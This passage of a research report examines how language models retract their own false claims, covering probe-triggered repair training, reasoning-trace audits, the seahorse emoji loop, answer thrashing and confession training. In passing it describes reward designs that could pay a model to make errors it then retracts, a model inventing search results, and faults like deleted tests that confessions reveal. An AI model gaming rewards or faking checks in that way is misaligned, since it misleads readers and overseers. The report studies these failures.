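3. The software opens a separate context, tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim, and asks it to maintain, retract or correct it.
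4. The model writes 32 alternative responses. One probe scores the retractions and another scores the corrections. The original Gemma also checks that each response is readable and specific.
5. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

A good correction scores up to 0.95 points and a good retraction up to 0.65, which favours replacing a false claim over withdrawing it. A further adjustment keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

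After training, the software runs the same detection while the model writes. It finds the most common action among the 32 responses, picks the highest-scoring response of that type, and inserts it directly after the doubtful claim. The model then continues writing from there. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 using probes.

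### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The full system cut the average number of uncorrected false claims per answer by 58%. The table shows that number at each stage. The last row subtracts successful repairs and adds back the true claims that the system wrongly withdrew.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
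| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| After counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | a further 13% |

The largest part of the improvement, 35 points, came from claims the model made after a repair was in the text. It made fewer claims in these answers, 59 instead of 63, but most of the improvement came from greater accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which changing an early fact from false to true did little to improve the rest of an answer. The two results are compatible if the repairs work mainly by changing how the model writes. After several admissions of error, the model may continue more cautiously, whatever the admissions were about. Prasad and colleagues interpret the effect this way.

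Their results for the untrained model support that reading. With the same detector, only about a fifth of its repairs succeeded, yet inserting them cut the number of false claims from 17.5 to 13.0. The quality of the repairs can hardly explain a drop that large. Inserting similar admissions at random points, including after true claims, would show how much the drop depends on the admissions being correct.

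Comparing the model before and after training also helps separate the effect of training from that of the software. With one response per claim instead of 32, the overall reduction was about 31% before training and 57% after it, so more than half of the 57% reduction was possible without training.

Fine-tuning on worked examples was less effective than reinforcement learning. When Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate repairs from the probes' training data, the overall reduction was 39.4%. When nothing was inserted, the fine-tuned model made as many false claims as the original. It retracted claims about three times as often as it fixed them. They ran this comparison only once.

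### What happens to 100 false claims

Take 100 false claims that the trained model makes while the full system is running. On average, their fates are:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| The probe misses the claim, and it stands | 44 |
| The probe catches it, and the model replaces it with a true claim | 12 |
| The probe catches it, and the model properly retracts it | 20 |
| The probe catches it, and the model mishandles it | 24 |

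About 32 of the 100 end in a successful repair. Better repairs could raise that figure to at most 56, and any further gain would require a better detector.

The probe determines when the model reconsiders, so the model controls only what it writes next. The published figures do not include how often the trained model retracts a claim without being prompted by a probe, so they are not evidence that it has learned to retract claims on its own.

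The categories also differ from this report's definitions of a retraction and a flag. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. In its repair, the model wrote that it was "not aware of" such a case in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, though it is close to a flag because it casts doubt on the claim without saying the claim is wrong.

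The opposite error also occurs. In another answer, the model rightly withdrew an invented trade case about Canadian dairy products, then added a new false claim about how such disputes are settled. The paper counts this as a mishandled claim, although the model retracted the original one.

### True claims and derailed answers

The probe also flags about nine true claims for every 100 false ones. Before training, the model maintained more than a third of these wrongly flagged claims. After training, it still had the option to maintain a claim but did so for at most about one in a thousand of them.

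This follows from the published scoring rules, which list points for corrections and retractions but none for correctly keeping a claim. Most of the flagged claims were false, so agreeing with the detector usually earned points. The model therefore lost its one chance to overrule a false alarm, and each answer now withdraws about one true claim on average.

Many of the published repairs open with "actually, let me check that", but the model runs no search at that point. Its only new information is that something has flagged the claim. A reader could easily think the model has checked the replacement and trust it more than they should.

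Inserted repairs can also spoil the rest of an answer. Prasad and colleagues describe an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case. The model first corrected a detail about a raid, then later wrote that it was not familiar with any case of that name. From then on it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. They found that about 3% of answers broke down in this way, typically after a wrong repair near the beginning that contradicted the premise of the question.

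In an earlier version of the system, the detector sometimes fired again right after a repair, causing a loop of repairs. Adding line breaks around the inserted text stopped this. The researchers had not trained the model to continue from answers containing repairs. They expect such training, together with a more capable model, to prevent the remaining failures.

### Paying for mistakes

A scorer that rewards repairs can also reward the mistakes that make them possible. In the earlier scoring example, abstaining scored 0, and a false claim cost k points if it stood and c points if the model retracted it. The scores should keep this order:

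0 > −c > −k

With k = 3 and c = 1, retracting "Aberdeen" scores better than leaving it in, and never writing it scores best. If retractions earned a bonus, c would be negative, and a model could score higher by writing an obvious falsehood and retracting it than by leaving the birthplace out. Setting c to zero removes that incentive, but then training doesn't discourage errors the model is likely to retract.

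Prasad and colleagues largely avoid the problem by separating the repair from the claim. The model learns only from its responses in the separate context, and each response is compared with others about the same claim, so making more false claims brings no extra reward. TruthRL lacks this protection because it gives one reward to a whole answer.

Fine-tuning on examples of retraction may also teach a model to make the mistakes it is meant to retract. Yang and Jia trained their models on each full response, including the wrong name, so the models may have become more likely to write wrong names as well as to reject them. All the test answers were chosen in advance, so the results cannot show whether this happened. The planted-error experiments avoided this risk by excluding the mistake from the text the model learned to write.

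### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

Prasad and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only one so far to train and test repairs in long factual prose. Its 999 test prompts covered biography, medicine, law and academic citations, which were all in the training data too, so it did not test the model on unfamiliar subjects. Gemini both supplied the labels for training and graded the final answers, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes and received credit for them. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

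The best evidence that the habit of retracting carries over to new subjects comes from Tsui, who found that reasoning traces from outside mathematics helped with mathematics. Those tests used planted errors, and Wu and colleagues found that a model's success on planted errors can predict very little about its success on natural ones. A convincing test would be to train a model to retract claims in biographies, then count its unprompted retractions of both true and false claims in another subject, such as law.

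One result bears on whether abstaining and retracting share a skill, though it shows the effect of retraction training on abstaining rather than the reverse. Gemma was trained only to repair claims it had already made, but it then made 10% fewer false claims even with no repairs inserted. The total number of claims barely changed (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so the drop was not simply due to the model making fewer claims. Training it to judge finished claims seems to have slightly improved its choice of which claims to write.

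## What reasoning models and deployed assistants are seen to do

When Gemma corrects a claim in its answer, the reader sees both the false claim and its withdrawal. Reasoning models do much of their correcting earlier, in the trace they write before the visible answer. A trace about Agnes Thorvald might read "She was born in Aberdeen. Wait, no, she taught there. It was Dundee", and the answer would then give only Dundee.

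For the reader, this is as good as if the model had never written "Aberdeen". The false claim stays in the prefix and can still affect what follows, but the model can withdraw it without harm because nobody has relied on it yet. So a trace solves the problem for any claim the model drafts, doubts and fixes before it answers.

Correcting errors in the reasoning trace does not help with a claim that first appears in the answer. For example, a model may work out Thorvald's birthplace in the trace but not mention the year she died until the answer. An error can also go uncorrected in the trace, and the answer may then state it without the doubts expressed there.

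Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, notes that a provider may show the full trace, a summary or nothing. If the trace is hidden, a model that wrote "Aberdeen" and retracted it looks the same as one that never wrote it. Even a visible trace is generated text and may not show how the model reached its answer.

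Counting the word "wait" is a poor way to measure how often models retract claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' mistakes, found the word in over 95% of traces from two Qwen 3.5 models, 17.6% from Mistral Small 4 and 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences partly reflect each developer's style. Models also often write "wait" before rechecking an answer that they then keep.

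### An audit of reasoning traces

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined what happens to false claims in reasoning traces. They used questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the correct answers are documented. They built the question set with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and kept only questions on which repeated answers agreed.

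The table compares 500 questions the model got right, 439 sound questions it got wrong, and 484 questions that contained three false facts and led it to a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini, with human supervision, split each trace into claims and judged whether the model kept, corrected or rejected the wrong ones. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Average per trace | Right answer | Wrong answer, sound question | Wrong answer, false facts in question |
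|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the model introduced | 0.73 | 6.73 | 5.25 |
| False claims it kept | 0.53 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| Phrases such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Share of its false claims corrected or rejected | 26% | 54% | 44% |
| "But wait" phrases per 1,000 tokens | 12.4 | 19.8 | 13.5 |

The model retracted about twice the share of its false claims in traces that ended in a wrong answer to a sound question. But it also made nine times as many false claims in those traces, so it did not retract nearly six times as many. A high rate of retraction may therefore be a sign that the final answer is wrong.

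Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors because the model revisits a doubtful claim and becomes more confident in it without any new support. The counts alone don't establish this, since a question the model knows little about would produce more false claims and more hesitation even if the hesitation did no harm. Longer traces also leave more room for "but wait". The phrase was 2.2 times as common per trace in wrong answers to sound questions as in right answers, but 1.6 times as common per 1,000 tokens.

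One of their examples shows reflection failing. The model was asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. It gave RFC 3866 a wrong title about email headers, when the document is actually about language tags in directories. In the published extract, the model writes "Wait" six times, each time reconsidering which older email standard might fit, but it never raises the possibility that the title is wrong. Near the end, it invents web search results as a check, including a page header that repeats the wrong title. It then falsely concludes that RFC 3866 replaced nothing.

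The model failed differently on questions with false facts built in. On average, it corrected or rejected 74% of the false facts and still reached a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues found that it sometimes spotted the error and then made up further claims so that the question would make sense. This resembles hallucination snowballing, except that the first false claim came from the user.

They report that the model resisted 92 of 863 such questions (10.66%). That figure is probably too low, because it counts only questions that passed their filters as clear rejections, and another 287 fell into neither group.

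### Putting the right fact into a trace

Lu and colleagues tested whether a trace would recover if its first false claim were corrected. They took 40 traces that ended in wrong answers, found the first false claim in each, and had another model write a correction in the style of the trace, beginning with something like "Hmm". They inserted the correction before, at or after the false claim, removed the rest of the trace, and let a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continue.

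The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the wrong outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of the cases. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. Yu and colleagues draw a general distinction between a model accepting a local fix and its final answer recovering.

The low success rate is not very surprising, because wrong traces contained several false claims on average and the edit addressed only the first. The 14-billion-parameter model may also have had less factual knowledge than the model that seems to have written the original traces. The experiment apparently had no comparison in which the model continued from the same place without a correction, so some of the 22.5% could be due to the fresh attempt. Sadi and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced the first wrong fact in ordinary answers.

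### Errors on facts the model knows

A reasoning trace can correct an answer only if the model already has the right information, which it usually does for mathematics and similar problems. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When an answer was wrong, a much larger Qwen model found the faulty step and decided whether it contradicted the context or stated a false fact. If the step stated a false fact, the larger model turned that fact into a separate question for the small model.

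The small model answered the separate question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination. The thinking model made very few errors from missing knowledge, but still made many on facts it had learned.

This is the fresh-session test from Zhang and colleagues' snowballing study, applied to traces, and it too makes the error easier to notice by isolating it. The sample also starts from wrong final answers, so the 70% describes only the errors that remain after reflection and leaves out every false step that the model retracted in time.

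The figure also may not apply to biographies, since Sadi and colleagues' models almost never got obscure facts right even in a fresh session. Reasoning for longer might fix many of the errors that Hu and colleagues found, but for most of the obscure facts it could at best lead a model to retract the claim or abstain.

Hu and colleagues used their result to design a training method. The model writes several solutions to a problem, then judges whether each step agrees with the other solutions. A step scores +1 for each solution that agrees with it, −1 for each that contradicts it and 0 for each that does neither. Solutions with the right final answer count for more. In a successful solution, steps that the others contradict get less reinforcement.

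Hu and colleagues' method partly addresses the problem that TruthRL gives every token in an answer the same credit. It mainly teaches a model to avoid the false step. They report better average scores than the methods they compared it with, but they did not count retractions.

### Retraction in visible answers

No published study appears to report how often 2026 models retract a claim unprompted in their visible answers. The closest is *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which secretly replaces every occurrence of one word in a model's own reply with an unrelated word, then lets the model continue. For example, "moss" might become "trombone" throughout the Thorvald biography.

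A panel of judge models then labels the reaction. "Flagged" means the reply remarks on the odd word. "Corrected" means it still gives the right answer, whether or not it mentions the swap, so this label includes what Jia and Mu call silent bypass. "Derailed" covers replies that become incoherent or fixate on the word. A reply can get more than one label.

Only the first label is close to a retraction or a flag as defined here. A model can also catch an unrelated word, like the forced word in Anthropic's introspection test, much more easily than its own hallucination. A high score on this benchmark would show that a model can object to its own text, but not that it does so when it hallucinates.

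### The seahorse emoji

The best-known retractions by deployed assistants come from requests for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. A proposal for one failed in 2018. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, published by heise online, reported that ChatGPT answered at length and contradicted itself repeatedly. The article condenses the reply to "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." Gemini and Meta AI answered the same question without difficulty.

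In exchanges users have posted, the assistant prints a dragon emoji, says it is a dragon, and announces the real seahorse emoji. It then prints a shrimp or a horse and retracts that too.

Theia Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models expect a seahorse emoji to exist because many people believe it does, and because it is a reasonable guess given how many other sea animals have one. Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, explains that a model prints a symbol by building an internal state that resembles the symbol's token. For this request, it combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The final layer then has to choose among the tokens that exist, and the closest match is some other symbol.

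On this account, the model detects the error only once the wrong symbol is in the prefix and it reads "dragon" instead of a seahorse. It then correctly retracts the symbol, but not the underlying false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. The next attempt starts from the same claim and fails in the same way.

The loop ends if the model instead retracts its belief that a seahorse emoji exists. In one posted exchange, a Qwen model printed several wrong symbols before stating that there was no such emoji. Gemini and Meta AI avoided the loop by saying so before printing any symbols.

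### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes a second case. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing".

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly reduces the problem to −½S = −12, so S is 24, but then gives the area as 48. It flags the error ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), apologises, states 24, and writes 48 again. At one point it writes a joke about being possessed by a demon. In the end it derives S = 24 again but gives 48 as its final answer.

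Anthropic often saw this on problems where the answer key used for training was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded the answer 48. Its researchers traced the model's "48" to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. The model seems to have memorised 48 as the answer, but its working kept producing 24.

In Tsui's test with 1 + 1, a model stopped without correcting a mistake it could easily identify. This model flags its mistake and writes the right replacement, but then gives the wrong answer again. A retraction adds words to the prefix but doesn't change the model's weights. If training has made one token very likely in response to a question, retracting it may not be enough to stop it from appearing again. The model also retracts 24 several times, so its retractions can't be used to tell which answer is right.

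In the seahorse case, the model has no way to print the intended output. In the triangle case, a memorised answer competes with a correct calculation. Most hallucinations involve neither problem. When a model wrongly writes "Aberdeen", the right word is available and the model may have no tendency to repeat the error, so a single retraction would probably be enough. The seahorse and triangle cases show that retraction can fail after the model has detected its error, but not that this is how it usually fails. The belief experiments suggest that it isn't.

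These reports also don't establish a rate. People share a chatbot's meltdown, but nobody posts a screenshot of an assistant that printed the wrong symbol and stopped, or that got the answer right, and we don't know how many people asked. Anthropic reports "a number of cases" of answer thrashing during training and none in ordinary pilot use. The only percentage in the system card is an estimate that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. That feature was also active in many long traces with no sign of distress, so the figure is a poor measure of how often answer thrashing occurs.

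### Confessing after the answer

A model might also admit a fault after it finishes its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept for this. When asked after its answer, the model writes a separate account, called a confession, of how well it followed its instructions and policies.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the paper behind the announcement, says that the reward for a confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. The researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking this way. According to an article of the same title in the ML Safety Newsletter, they added the confession step to ordinary reinforcement learning 25% of the time.

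Because the two rewards are separate, as in Prasad and colleagues' system, the model gains no reward by committing a fault in order to admit it and loses none by admitting one.

The method depends on the assumption that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. The paper finds "some justification" for this, especially where the model's misbehaviour is egregious. Cheating on a programming task usually leaves evidence in the text, such as a deleted test, while giving a false birthplace leaves none.

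The tests covered hallucination as well as instruction following, but an honest report can reveal only the errors the model detects. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, for example, Gemma judged most of its own wrong trivia answers to be correct. An honest confession from such a model would omit those errors, so a low rate of concealed faults would not mean a low rate of missed hallucinations.

A confession is also revision on request, like the "I am unsure" that R-Tuning adds when prompted. The confession leaves the answer unchanged. Someone monitoring the system could use it to withhold or annotate the answer, but a reader who sees only the biography still reads "Aberdeen".

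### A large model that corrects a small one's opening

One recent system includes visible corrections by design. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for smartwatches and smart glasses to start responding without waiting for a remote server. A tiny model on the device, with 8 to 30 million parameters, writes the first few words, which the user sees at once. A large model on the server then continues the sentence. The opening is already on the screen by then and can't be deleted, so any correction has to come in the text that follows.

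The large model has instructions to continue the opening smoothly, but to correct it if it has gone wrong. Qwen3-235B corrected 3.7% of 4-word openings, 8.4% of 8-word openings and 16.4% of 16-word openings, or about one correction per 100 words of opening text at each length. Cheng and colleagues recommend handing over to the large model after 4 to 8 words.

Retraction recall cannot be calculated from these figures, because the researchers do not report how many openings were wrong. The conditions are also unusually favourable. The instructions warn the large model that the opening may be bad, and a much weaker model wrote it, so an error is likely to conflict with what the large model would have written. The result shows that a capable model can repair a sentence partway through when it is warned that the opening may be bad.

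The researchers tried three styles of repair:

- **Explicit correction** starts with the word "Correction:" and states the problem in one sentence.
- **Natural recovery** changes direction with a bridging sentence of at most twelve words.
- **Humorous recovery** treats the bad opening as a deliberate detour.

Fifteen people each ranked the three styles on ten questions. They liked natural recovery best and explicit correction least. The sample is very small, the openings were mostly replies to everyday requests for advice or information, and the rankings don't measure what people believed after reading. Cheng and colleagues still recommend explicit correction where accuracy matters most.

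### What a retraction does for the reader

People often keep relying on information after learning it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A reader who sees a false claim visibly retracted is therefore worse off than one who never saw it. In the scoring example for abstention and retraction, this is a reason to set c, the penalty that remains after a retraction, above zero.

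No experiment seems to have measured this effect when a language model retracts its own claim within an answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* comes closest, although its false claims came from users. The researchers gave seven models false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. Others mentioned it in passing, in a student's request for search terms for an exam or a professor's request for papers on the subject.

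Across these requests for information, 65.3% of responses pushed back in some way, but 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses. The agreement usually came first. The average response was 46.7 lines long, and two or three of those lines contained pushback. Starting the output with "Wait a minute" made models object more often, but in some cases they also objected to more true statements.

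The researchers then tested the effect on 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale, read a model's response to each, and rated the statements again. The responses either refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, agreed and then pushed back indirectly, or only agreed.

| Share of ratings that called the false statement inaccurate afterwards | English speakers | German speakers |
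|---|---|---|
| After indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| After explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction, and even then they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. For Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings, which the researchers had not expected.

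The study probably understates the effect of a clear correction. The statements came from difficult exam questions, the responses were long and technical, and the participants thought their task was to judge search suggestions. A reader who has asked where Thorvald was born would pay more attention to a sentence about her birthplace. But a retraction has to undo a claim the same model has just made with confidence, which may be harder than refuting a claim the reader already had in mind.

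For English and German readers, these results favour "That is wrong: she was born in Dundee, not Aberdeen" over a remark that accounts of her early life vary. But the blunt version resembles the style that participants in Cheng and colleagues' study liked least. A developer who trained a model on readers' ratings could inadvertently teach it to word its retractions so vaguely that readers miss them.
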